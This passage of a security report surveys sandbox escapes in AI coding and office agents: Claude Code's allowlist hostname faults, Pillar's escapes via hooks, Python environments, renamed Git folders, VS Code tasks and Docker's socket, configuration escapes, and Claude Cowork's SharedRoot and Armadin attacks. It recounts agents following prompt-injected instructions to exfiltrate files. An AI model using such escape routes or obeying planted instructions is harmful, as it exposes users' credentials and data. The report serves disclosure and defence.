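Rejecting null bytes would fix the reported fault in Claude Code, but the code that checks a hostname and the code that looks it up could still handle other hostnames differently. Cantina found a mismatch of this kind in how Node.js verified the identity of servers. Some writing systems have their own full stop, which the Node.js resolver converted to an ordinary dot before a lookup, but the code that checked the server's certificate did not convert it. That code counted three parts in a name that the resolver treated as having four, so it accepted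 a wildcard certificate that should not have applied. Node.js rated the flaw, CVE-2026-48618, as high severity.

Capital letters caused another mismatch. Domain names are case-insensitive, but Node.js compared them case-sensitively when a server chose which certificate rules to apply to a visitor. A name in capitals matched no entry, so the server used its default rules, which could be weaker. Converting names to lower case first would have prevented this. So would refusing connections that matched no entry, though that would also have turned away some legitimate visitors.

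Standardizing hostnames doesn't change the limits Anthropic had already documented. Even a proxy that reads every hostname correctly can't distinguish a legitimate upload to a permitted domain from data theft.

### Who was exposed

Guan puts the second exposure at about five and a half months. By his count, it began when Anthropic opened the sandbox to all users on October 20, 2025, and ended in early April 2026 with version 2.1.90. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it published the fix in the library on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31. By either account, version 2.1.90 has the fix. For the first five weeks, until November 26, users with an empty allowlist were also exposed.

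In those months, the faults affected only Claude Code users who had enabled the sandbox, which is off by default, because other users had no allowlist to bypass. An attacker also needed to get hostile code into the sandbox, through prompt injection or a malicious package. Guan had shown separately that prompt injection was practical. In an attack he calls Comment and Control, instructions hidden in GitHub comments and in the titles of proposed code changes let an attacker take over agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He argues that an attacker could have combined this with the null-byte fault.

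Lyons (2026), in the Register article *Even Claude agrees*, writes that such an attacker could have taken cloud and GitHub credentials, source code, and data from cloud metadata services and internal systems that the sandbox could reach. Guan advises anyone who ran a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period as a possible data leak.

No one has reported an actual theft, and OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, notes no confirmed exploitation. This is at best weak evidence that no theft occurred, because people who had never heard of the fault had no reason to look for signs of it.

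### The dispute over silent fixes

Guan's main complaint is that Anthropic did not properly inform its users. For the first fault, Anthropic assigned a CVE to sandbox-runtime but not to Claude Code. In the release notes for Claude Code 2.0.55, it listed a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" but did not mention security. When Guan asked for a separate CVE, Anthropic replied, "The root cause is in the library." For the second fault, there was no CVE for either product, no advisory and no release note.

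Guan reported the second fault on April 3, 2026 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports from outside researchers. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. A spokesperson told Lyons that the company had already found and fixed the problem itself, and that "anyone can view" the change in the library's public repository. Guan accepts that timeline but objects that nobody told users that the security boundary they had set up had not worked.

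Anthropic has a reasonable case for the first fault's CVE naming the sandbox-runtime library, since the fault was in that library and other projects can use it. But most people who install Claude Code have never heard of sandbox-runtime, so an advisory about it is unlikely to reach them. Guan points to a critical flaw in React, a popular library for building web pages, that also affected Next.js, a framework built on React. Vercel, which develops Next.js, published its own advisory. Guan told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ over issuing CVEs, but that "the advisory is a must".

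His argument for advisories is stronger than his argument for a second CVE. Updating Claude Code stops further leaks, but it can't recover a stolen key. Users need to know about the exposure so they can replace their credentials and check old network records. A change in a public repository is poor notice because it reaches people who follow the code closely, including attackers looking for faults that other users have not yet patched.

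Companies sometimes delay an advisory for a similar reason, since it also shows attackers where to look. That can justify waiting until most users have updated, but it is a weaker reason for silence seven weeks after the fix, when Guan published his findings and Lyons reported that there was still no advisory. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), a warning from Thailand's national incident response team, appeared on May 21, a day after Lyons's article.

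Guan also told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users with no sandbox at least know they have no boundary. This goes a little too far, since the sandbox still limited file writes during both faults. Without the sandbox, Claude Code asks for approval before running most commands, but this is a weak check, as Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests. Still, the sandbox did replace some of that human checking. It reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, so a user who relied on it could let far more commands run without looking at them.

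Anthropic's later essay on containing Claude describes a filter failure in Claude Cowork, a separate product. The essay also discusses Claude Code settings files that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project, but it does not mention either allowlist fault. Anthropic has since handled CVEs less consistently than Guan's complaint might suggest. In November 2026, a post by rulestack (2026) on the developer site dev.to described a different sandbox flaw, on macOS, with a CVE for Claude Code itself, CVE-2026-88968.

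## Coding agents whose files were run outside the sandbox

The faults in Claude Code's allowlist let sandboxed code out through the network. Code can also get out through the files an agent writes. A coding agent has to write in the project folder to do its job, and other programs on the same computer read that folder and sometimes run what it contains.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) described seven vulnerabilities in coding agents. In most of them, the agent's files were run outside the sandbox. The three work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, and published their findings on July 20. The vulnerabilities affected Cursor, a code editor built around AI; OpenAI's Codex; and two Google products, Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal, and Antigravity, a code editor.

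### A permitted write and a trusted reader

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a library, and the library's README contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and writes a settings file in the project folder, which the sandbox allows. The code editor, which runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, reads the settings file and starts the program named there. That program can read login keys, change files anywhere in the developer's account and connect to any server. The developer sees no approval prompt, because the agent only wrote a file.

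Editors treat project settings this way because teams use them to keep building, testing and formatting consistent, and because until recently a person had usually written them. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sandbox's builders must consider what outside programs do with the agent's files, as well as what the agent can run and write. Pillar sells software that watches for outside programs running those files, so it benefits from presenting this as the central problem. But the vendors accepted nearly all of the findings as real, even where they disagreed about severity.

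### Hooks, Python, Git and editor tasks

A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set moment, for instance to format code when an agent finishes its turn. Claude Code keeps a project's hooks in the `.claude` folder, which Cursor also reads for compatibility. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor's sandboxed agent could create the settings file in that folder. When the agent's turn ended, Cursor's hook engine ran the command outside the sandbox without asking the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 and notes that a malicious project could also already contain the file. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. Cohen suspects that compatibility features like this one get less scrutiny because security reviews focus on a product's own settings folder.

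Python projects usually have a virtual environment, which is a folder with the project's own libraries and a link to the Python interpreter. Cursor comes with a Python extension that searches for these folders when a project opens and runs each interpreter it finds to learn its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox, but the agent is allowed to write inside the folders. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace the interpreter with a script that ran the attacker's commands and then started the real interpreter, so the extension received a normal response and nothing looked wrong.

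Cursor took longer to repair this flaw than the others. Lisichkin's logs show successful escapes on February 16, 2026, and according to the security company Backslash Security, Cursor fixed the flaw on July 14. The fix shipped as version 3.1.2, on an older release line that Cursor maintained alongside its main one. The main line had reached version 3.11 four days earlier, so a copy of Cursor with a version number above 3.1.2 doesn't necessarily have the fix.

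In another case, the trusted program was Git, which records a project's history. Git normally keeps its settings in a folder called `.git`, and those settings can name helper programs for it to run. Cursor's macOS sandbox blocked the agent from writing to `.git/config`, but Git also lets a project keep this folder under another name, with a small file pointing to it. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, had the agent set up a project that way, and the sandbox's rule did not match the new path. Cursor's Git extension detected the project and ran Git to check its status, and Git ran the attacker's helper outside the sandbox. The helper opened the macOS Calculator, which the sandboxed agent could not open directly. This showed that another process had run the command.

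MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), published in February, records an earlier sandbox escape in Cursor through badly protected `.git` settings. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

Google built Antigravity on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which can run a command, called a "task", whenever the user opens a folder. Antigravity's tools blocked the agent from writing to `.git` and to several sensitive files in the VS Code settings folder, but they did not block writes to the file that defines tasks. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that the agent could write a task, switch on automatic tasks and ask the user to restart Antigravity. When the user reopened the project, VS Code's task runner ran the command outside the sandbox.

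### Docker's socket and three vendors' answers

Docker's daemon is a background program that starts containers for other programs. It receives their requests through a socket, a local channel that appears in the file system. *AI-Jail* (2026), a post by the developer of a sandbox tool, explains that control of the socket amounts to control of the host because the daemon runs with administrator rights and will share any host folder with a container on request. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine, which has its own connection to the user's home folder.

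Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used macOS sandbox profiles that block everything their developers have not explicitly allowed. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes one method that got past all three. With network access turned on, the agent could contact the Docker daemon and have it start a container with extra privileges. Code in that container could then access the shared home folder, read the user's keys and change a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The agent sent its requests directly to Docker, so it did not have to wait for a program to find one of its files.

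Cursor agreed that this was a flaw and fixed it in version 3.0.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* states that an attack also required Docker Desktop and a related command-line tool. OpenAI paid Lisichkin for the report and agreed that the behavior was unintended, but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It said that Codex now refuses access to such sockets unless the user's settings allow it. This is a sensible default, though it seems not to have applied in the version Lisichkin tested, where turning on network access was enough to allow access. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. Documentation helps people who read it, but leaves the route open. Pillar's summary table marks the Docker finding as fixed, which is accurate only for Cursor.

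### A command list and a permissive profile

Pillar's two remaining cases came from gaps in the vendors' own rules. Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, ran commands on its "safe" list without approval and outside the sandbox. The list included a Git command that normally displays a past change. Fogel (2026) found in *GitPwned* that an attacker could use this command's options to write text of their choice to a file, including the project's Git settings. The next time the user compared two versions of the code, Git ran the program named in those settings.

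Bugcrowd, which screens vulnerability reports for OpenAI, at first could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that the same model might comply on another attempt, and that nothing would then stop the command. OpenAI accepted the report, scored the flaw 8.6 and released a fix four weeks after his submission. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, explains that Codex now inspects a Git command's options and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

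Antigravity's macOS profile permitted everything except what it listed, the opposite of the other three products' profiles. macOS itself tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services, the part of the system that opens applications, refuses to start a tagged program. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, built an application on a type of file system that cannot store these tags. Google's list of exceptions did not stop the agent from attaching such a file system. Launch Services found no tag and started the application outside the sandbox. Apple had closed a similar route in July 2023, but its changes did not help under such a permissive profile.

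| Product | Cause | Identifier and score | Fix | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook engine ran commands from an agent-written file | CVE-2026-48124, 8.5 | 3.0.0 | Fixed |
| Cursor | Python extension ran an interpreter the agent had replaced | CVE-2026-73217, 7.7 | 3.1.2 | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git extension trusted settings in an unprotected folder | CVE pending in July 2026 | 3.0.0 | Fixed |
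| Cursor | Agent could reach Docker's socket | CVE-2026-73218, 7.7 | 3.0.0 | Fixed |
| Codex | Agent could reach Docker's socket | None | No separate patch reported | Paid for the report, classed it as informational |
| Gemini CLI | Agent could reach Docker's socket | None | None reported | Called the risk documented |
| Codex CLI | "Safe" Git commands could write files | WS-2026-0013, 8.6; no CVE | 0.95.0 | Fixed, paid a bounty |
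| Antigravity | VS Code ran an agent-written task | None | None reported | Accepted as valid, lowered the rating |
| Antigravity | macOS profile permitted too much | None | None reported | Accepted as valid, lowered the rating |

Some of the CVEs appeared long after the fixes. Cursor fixed its Docker flaw in version 3.0, released on April 2, but the CVE record appeared on August 11, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026). During those four months, users who had put off the update could not have learned about the flaw from a vulnerability scanner.

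### A search tool that ran before the checks

Pillar had found another sandbox escape in Antigravity earlier in the year. The product's Secure Mode, which CyberScoop describes as Google's highest security setting for its agents, limits network access, blocks writes outside the project and runs every shell command in a sandbox. But Antigravity did not treat its built-in tools, including one that finds files by name, as shell commands.

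Antigravity's search tool passed the agent's search text to a command-line program called `fd`. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, found that the tool did not check this text or mark it as a search term. `fd` therefore treated text formatted like an option as an option, and one of its options runs a program on every file it finds. The agent was allowed to write scripts in the project, so it could write one and then run it on the host through a search. Secure Mode's checks did not apply because Antigravity ran the search before reaching them.

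Lisichkin confirmed that the escape worked with Secure Mode on and automatic command execution off, the most cautious configuration available. He reported it on January 7, 2026. Google fixed it on February 28 and paid a bounty in March. Two small changes would have prevented it: rejecting text that isn't a plausible file name, and marking where `fd`'s options end.

### Settings that take effect at the next start

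A coding agent can also be the program that loads an unsafe file. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, April 7, 2026) reports that in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, sandboxed code could change settings that the agent would read when the user next started it. The new settings could then cause a command to run on the host. The three researchers, who work for Cymulate, a company that sells security testing, call this a configuration-based sandbox escape.

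On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox protected the project's settings file by making it read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have one, so sandboxed code could create the file and add a hook that ran outside the sandbox at the start of the next session. The mistake resembles the empty allowlist, where having nothing to list also removed the protection. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2, 16 days after the report.

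Codex CLI had a similar gap. If a project had no Codex settings folder, the agent's file-writing tool could create one without the user's approval. One setting names a program that Codex runs after each turn, for example to show a desktop notification. Codex ran this program outside the sandbox, though a user who checked would still have seen the sandbox switched on. Another setting turned the sandbox off.

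OpenAI closed Cymulate's report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues answered that prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and that their video showed Codex creating the missing folder without asking the user. OpenAI did not reply. Its position is also hard to reconcile with the bounty it paid for Fogel's report, which relied on prompt injection too. It paid that bounty on February 17, a week before it closed Cymulate's report.

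In Gemini CLI, the problem reached beyond the project because Google gave the sandbox container write access to the Gemini settings folder in the user's home directory. A hook placed there would run the next time the user started Gemini CLI in any project. The folder also held a login token for the user's Google account, which sandboxed code could read and send away without waiting for a restart. On Windows, Gemini CLI also looked in the project folder for a program it needed to set up the container, so it could run a fake copy that the agent had left there. Google acknowledged the report on January 7 but had neither released a fix nor announced a decision when Cymulate published 90 days later.

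Cursor had a comparable fault on Windows. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes how the editor looked for Git in several places, including the open project, and repeatedly ran a malicious program named Git without asking the user. A downloaded project could contain the program, so an attacker didn't need the agent.

### Whether anyone broke the sandbox

News coverage simplified Pillar's findings. The Next Web's headline, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, covers all four products, but Cohen and colleagues wrote that the agent did not need to break the sandbox "in almost every case". The article also credits three vendors with patches and discusses Google separately, but only three companies make the four products. Pillar's reports describe patches from two of them, Cursor's developer and OpenAI.

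The headline fits three of the seven vulnerabilities well. In the hook settings, Python environment and editor task cases, the agent wrote files it was allowed to write, and another program ran them. The Git folder case is less clear, because Cursor had a rule meant to prevent that attack, but the rule failed to stop it. In the Docker case, the sandbox should have closed the connection to Docker's socket. Codex ran its "safe" Git commands outside the sandbox. In Antigravity's macOS case, the flaw was in the sandbox's profile, and no editor feature had to pick up a file later.

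"Never broken" is therefore accurate only in the sense that Seatbelt enforced each profile as the vendor had written it. Several of those profiles and exceptions did not do what the vendor intended. For comparison, The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) covers two flaws, named DuneSlide, in how Cursor's sandbox handled file paths. They scored 9.8 for severity. Cursor fixed them in version 3.0 along with three of Pillar's findings, so users of older versions were exposed to both kinds of failure.

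### Why Google lowered its ratings

Google accepted both of Pillar's July findings in Antigravity as security vulnerabilities but lowered their ratings because it considered them "difficult to exploit". For the macOS profile, it said an attacker would need to trick the user, or the user would need to trust a project containing hidden instructions.

The macOS attack worked only if Secure Mode, which Antigravity turns on by default, was off and the user had let the agent run commands without approval. The search-tool flaw needed neither condition, and Google fixed it and paid for the report. Lisichkin objects that people choose automatic approval when they are tired of prompts, and turn on the sandbox to make that safe. He is probably right about the people most at risk, but they are only some of Antigravity's users.

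Google's reasoning is weaker for the editor task, which bypassed Secure Mode. The user had to restart Antigravity and reopen the project, which most developers do routinely. People also want a sandbox for working on projects that may contain hostile text, so it makes little sense to count such work as an obstacle. Cursor's flaws had preconditions too. Its Docker flaw still scored 7.7, in the high range, with special conditions and some user involvement factored into the score.

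### A misplaced boundary or a faulty one

One view is that these cases come from a design error: the builders put the boundary around the agent's process, although programs outside it use the agent's files. The number of vendors affected supports this view. Check Point Research had described an earlier Codex flaw in which files supplied by a project became "trusted execution material". On September 1, 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight more findings in seven coding agents. According to the security company Grith, all eight used the same Git setting that Cohen had used against Cursor, and four were still unpatched at publication.

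Stronger isolation does not fix a boundary that is in the wrong place. Lisichkin argues that sandboxes of this type are unsuitable because the agent's process shares a kernel with the host. That is a fair criticism of Antigravity's macOS profile, but the shared kernel does not explain most of the other cases. Gemini CLI used a container and still exposed its settings folder. A microVM would not have stopped the Python attack if Cursor, running on the host, had opened the same project folder.

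The other view is that these are ordinary implementation flaws, because the builders understood the danger but made mistakes in guarding against it. Cursor had a rule for Git's settings, Google had a list of protected editor files, and Anthropic had a read-only lock, but each protection missed a case. Cursor and Anthropic closed the reported gaps without replacing their sandboxes. An earlier Codex flaw fits this description even better. Fogel recounts that Codex decided where the model was allowed to write by using the working folder that the model had named.

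These cases differ in whether the fault lay in the implementation or the design. Claude Code's missing lock is plainly an implementation flaw, because the rule was right but the code applied it only some of the time. Cursor's Python case is closer to a design error, because no rule failed. Cursor treated the whole project folder as harmless data, even though the folder contained programs that its own extension would run. Codex's list of safe commands was a weak design, because a command's name doesn't determine what it will do.

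### Protecting named files or distrusting all of them

Vendors can fix such a flaw by blocking the agent from writing to the affected file. This is quick and rarely disturbs the user's work, but it left Antigravity with a list of protected files that included several editor files and omitted the one for tasks. In the Python case, such a list would barely help, because Cursor's extension recognizes an environment by its folder's contents, not its name. Lisichkin got the extension to run programs from folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`.

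A better version of this repair protects files according to what they do. For Git, the sandbox would follow the pointer to the settings and protect that location. For Python, it would stop the agent from creating the marker files and programs that make up an environment, though this would also prevent the agent from setting one up when the user wanted one. A vendor could go further and forbid all writes except to approved paths. Lisichkin considers that stronger than a list of forbidden files but thinks it still addresses the wrong problem, because the editor would still trust whatever the agent was allowed to write.

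The alternative is to treat everything the agent writes as untrusted and change the programs that read it. Cohen describes two ways to do this for hooks. In the weaker one, Cursor shows the user the command and the file it came from, and asks for approval before running a hook from the project. This depends on users reading the prompt, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all of theirs. In the stronger one, Cursor runs the hook in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, so the hook still works but has no more access than those commands.

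A program can also ignore the dangerous part of a file. Grith tested a hostile Git setting in three configurations. Git ran the attacker's program by default and with a safeguard Git's developers added in 2022. It did not run the program when the software calling Git blanked the setting, as Claude Code does every time it calls Git. Blanking the setting works wherever the settings file is and whoever wrote it, but Git has other settings that start programs, and each must be blanked too.

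macOS marks the files a sandboxed process writes, and Launch Services refuses to start them, so Apple can block files by origin without a list of dangerous names. Lisichkin defeated the system by putting the files where the mark could not be stored. An editor that tracked which files came from the agent would face the same problem of losing track of their origin whenever someone copied, renamed or merged them. It could refuse to run any file of unknown origin, but that would block most files in an ordinary project.

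Docker's daemon needs a different fix because it acts on requests, not files. *AI-Jail* now blocks access to the daemon's socket unless the user turns it on, an option that comes with a warning. This protects people who don't need Docker. For agents that need it, Docker provides each with its own daemon inside a microVM, so the agent can start containers without sending requests to the host's daemon.

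Even a strict version of these repairs doesn't protect developers who run the agent's code outside the sandbox. Developers ask for code because they intend to run it, and in an ordinary terminal it runs with all of their permissions. If they run the tests there, a hostile line in a test file can do harm without a hook, task or Git setting. Reading the changes first may catch it, and running the tests inside the sandbox limits the damage if it goes unnoticed.

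## Claude Cowork's virtual machine and its links to the user's computer

Most of the coding agents in Pillar's cases shared a kernel with the computer that their sandboxes protected, which Lisichkin considered a basic weakness. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026 for office work such as reports and spreadsheets, avoided this weakness by running Claude's code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. Researchers still found a way to reach the Mac's files from the virtual machine without exploiting a fault in the hypervisor.

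### Why Anthropic chose a virtual machine

Claude Code relies partly on developers to judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic did not expect office workers to do that, so it wanted a boundary that was always on. Felix, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, wrote on Hacker News that the virtual machine gave Claude a computer it could set up freely. He added that no other kind of sandbox let Anthropic make equally sound guarantees about what Claude could do.

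Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, a March 2026 study of the Mac version, found that each session had its own user account in the virtual machine and a freshly formatted disk. At first, the agent loop, which passes messages between the user, the model and its tools, also ran in the virtual machine. Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop to the user's computer. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's guide for administrators, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Claude's file tools ran directly on the user's computer under the application's own permission checks. Shell commands and code that Claude wrote still ran in the virtual machine.

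Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 essay on containment that the guest received the folder the user had chosen and a `.claude` settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". The essay lists six isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest's kernel, so they should hold even if an attacker gains root in the guest. The other four depend on the guest's kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because it relied on the outer two. Consistent with this approach, Pluto Security found that the service managing sessions inside the guest ran as root with several standard protections switched off, and that the guest had no firewall rules of its own.

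### What connected the guest to the computer

Cowork needed several connections to be useful. Some of them bypassed the virtual machine altogether.

| Connection | What Claude could use | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected folders | Files in folders the user chose | The user's approval, and modes such as read-only or no deletion |
| Network | Permitted domains, such as GitHub and package stores | A proxy on the host that checked domain names |
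| Browser control | The user's own Chrome, including its logged-in accounts | The user's decision to install an extension; no limit from the virtual machine |
| Screen control | The user's desktop and applications | Cowork's permission settings; no limit from the virtual machine |
| Local connectors | Programs on the host, such as databases | The user's or administrator's choice of connectors; no limit from the virtual machine |

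The user's stored passwords stayed in the host's keychain, and the guest received only a temporary token for its session.

Anthropic describes an attack, demonstrated by an outside researcher, that sent a user's files out through the network connection. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function available there.

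Anthropic's fix was to add a second proxy that intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and rejects any that lack the session's token. Anthropic says this proxy runs inside the virtual machine, but Pluto Security says it runs on the host. If Anthropic's account is right, an attacker with root in the virtual machine could probably interfere with the proxy.

### How SharedRoot reached the Mac's files

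On July 23, 2026, the company Accomplish AI published an attack called SharedRoot on the Mac version of Claude Cowork. Oren Yomtov, a security researcher there, connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent a short message. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac, "with no permission prompt anywhere". The agent could reach login keys and cloud credentials. In a real attack, the instructions could come from a document in the connected folder.

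Claude's code ran in the guest as an ordinary user, so the attack first had to gain root there. It did so through CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that edits network packets. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory and shares them among programs. If a packet's data lies in this shared memory, the kernel must make a private copy before editing it.

Debian's *CVE-2026-46331* explains that the kernel calculated which part of memory to copy only once, before a series of edits. The calculation left out an adjustment that became known only during each edit, so the kernel could write to memory it had not copied. An ordinary user could exploit this to change the shared copy of a file they were only allowed to read. If the file was a program that ran as root, the user could gain root's rights. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw by repeating the calculation for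 every edit.

The flaw had been public for weeks when Accomplish published, although TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls it a zero-day, a term for a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* dates the CVE to June 16 and the warning about gaining root to June 26, and gives a severity score of 7.8. The flaw affects every Ubuntu release from 18.04 onward, though 26.04 has a protection that blocks the attack. Cowork's guest ran an older release, which *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026) recorded in January as Ubuntu 22.04 with kernel 6.8. Cowork came with its own disk image for the guest, so updating macOS did not update the guest's kernel.

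Cowork shared the Mac's file system with the guest through VirtioFS, which lets a virtual machine use files on its host. The share was writable, and Cowork relied on permissions inside the guest to restrict it to root. Claude's ordinary account could access only the connected folders, so the sandbox appeared to work as intended from that account. If Cowork had shared only those folders with the guest, root access in the guest would have done little harm to the Mac.

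With VirtioFS, the guest's kernel sends file requests to software on the host, which opens the files. Once the attacker had root in the guest, they could use the share like a local folder. The hypervisor still kept the guest out of the host's memory, but it allowed access to the host's files because Cowork had shared them. The attacker did not gain administrator rights on the Mac, but they could reach whatever the logged-in user could, which for most people includes everything they would want to protect.

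Anthropic may have shared so much of the host's disk because users can connect more folders during a session. With a broad share already in place, the guest could make a new folder available without the host setting up another share. Virtual machines are a sound way to isolate code, but this one was misconfigured. Only the guest's own kernel kept Claude's code away from the rest of the disk, and Anthropic had expected that attackers might defeat that kernel.

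### Armadin's route into the Windows version

Armadin, a security company led by Kevin Mandia, attacked the Windows version by using a program already running on the host to gain root inside the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how Armadin escaped the limits on a single session and took over the rest of the virtual machine. It does not describe an escape from the virtual machine to Windows.

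On Windows, a background service passes commands to the virtual machine, but only from programs that carry Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin could not forge the signature, so it placed a malicious library beside Claude's program, which loaded the library when it started. The malicious code then ran inside a genuine Anthropic program, so the service accepted its commands.

The service also passed on two settings without checking them. Cowork normally created a new user with few rights for each command, but when the first setting, a resume flag, was on, it ran the command as any existing user the caller named, including root. The second setting replaced the list of permitted domains for a single command, and a wildcard there turned off network filtering. The caller could therefore choose the filter's rules, whereas in Claude Code's allowlist faults hostile code got past the filter.

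Armadin used both settings in one request to run a command as root, escape the session's sandbox and send the virtual machine's password file to an outside server. The service was supposed to keep each client to its own session, but according to SiliconANGLE it relied on clients to enforce that limit. A stricter service would keep its own record of which client owned each session, refuse requests to run as root, and take the domain list from the user's or administrator's settings.

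### Whether these were vulnerabilities

Armadin reported its findings on March 20, 2026. Four days later, Anthropic replied that they did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. This argument is strong, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files and contact outside servers without Cowork. Root access in the virtual machine therefore adds little to what they can steal.

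It does add a place to work that a company's security software cannot inspect, which was Armadin's broader concern about putting virtual machines on office computers. Anthropic acknowledges this blind spot. The signature check also suggests that Anthropic wanted some protection against other programs on the same computer. Armadin showed that this protection failed, even if the consequences were limited.

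A similar flaw on the Mac did receive a CVE identifier. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes how Cowork started its virtual machine without checking the disk image for changes. An attacker already running code as the user could alter the image and run their own code in the guest at every later start. Rapid7 advises users to install a version of Claude Desktop later than 1.2278.0. A flaw can therefore count as a vulnerability even if exploiting it requires running code on the host, although this one also gave the attacker a lasting presence in the guest.

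Anthropic's objection to Armadin's report does not apply to SharedRoot, which starts inside the guest, where Cowork runs unreviewed code. According to The Next Web, Anthropic nevertheless closed the SharedRoot report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. The article gives no reason. Anthropic could fairly say that the kernel flaw was not its own and that Linux's developers had already fixed it. But Anthropic had decided what to share with the guest, and a patched kernel protects the Mac only until someone finds another way to gain root in the guest.

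The researchers' argument is stronger. People who chose Cowork because it used a virtual machine could reasonably expect the boundary to hold even against code running as root in the guest, since that is a main advantage of a virtual machine over a container. Anthropic had said that its two outer mechanisms would hold in that case. An attack was less likely to succeed because hostile instructions still had to reach Claude and Claude had to follow them, but Anthropic's claim was still inaccurate. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 Mac users running local sessions were exposed.

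### Repairing the share

The most direct fix is for the host to share only the folders the user has connected. An attacker with root in the guest could then reach only those folders. Sharing the whole disk as read-only would be a weaker fix, because the attacker could still copy the user's login keys, even though they could no longer change the user's files.

The Next Web lists three steps for people who keep running Cowork locally. They can restrict file sharing, apply stricter protections to Cowork's background service, and disable unprivileged user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary users access to kernel functions they could not otherwise reach. Only restricting file sharing removes what an attacker gains from root. All three steps require technical knowledge, although Anthropic had chosen not to make Cowork's users deal with shell commands.

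### Cloud execution and the remaining local sessions

Anthropic has since moved most of Cowork off users' computers. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), remote sessions began on July 7, when Cowork also became available on the web and phones. That was 16 days before Accomplish published SharedRoot, so the publication cannot have prompted the move.

In a cloud session, a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers runs both the agent loop and the code. It has no shared copy of the Mac's disk for an attacker to find. When Claude needs a local file, the sandbox sends a request to the Claude Desktop application on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the user's permissions are checked for each request and that only connected folders are available. The folder limit is therefore outside the sandbox, where an attacker with root access to the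 sandbox can't remove it. This protection depends on the desktop application checking requests correctly.

The user gives up some privacy in return, because any file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic removed the setting that let individual customers keep tasks on their own computers and began running all new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* directs people who want local tasks to Claude Code. Claude Code has a process sandbox instead of a virtual machine, and the sandbox is off by default.

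Individual customers can still finish tasks they started on their computers before October 6, and companies with existing desktop installations can continue to run Cowork locally. The current overview describes the local virtual machine in almost the same words as the June version. Neither that page nor the release notes through early November mention a narrower file share or an updated guest kernel.

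Anthropic could have made either change without announcing it, as it did with the second fault in Claude Code's allowlist. Until Anthropic says otherwise, administrators who still run Cowork locally should assume that root in the guest can reach the user's files. They can move staff to cloud sessions, or keep Cowork off computers that hold valuable credentials.

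## DNS lookups from an AWS sandbox described as offline

Running an agent's code on a provider's servers, as Anthropic now does for most Cowork sessions, keeps the code away from the user's disk, but the provider still has to control what the code can contact. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of AWS services for building and running AI agents, includes a code interpreter with a setting that AWS described as having no external network access. From at least September 2025 until April 2026, except while a short-lived fix was in place in November, code under that setting could exchange data with outside servers through DNS lookups.

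### Three network modes around one virtual machine

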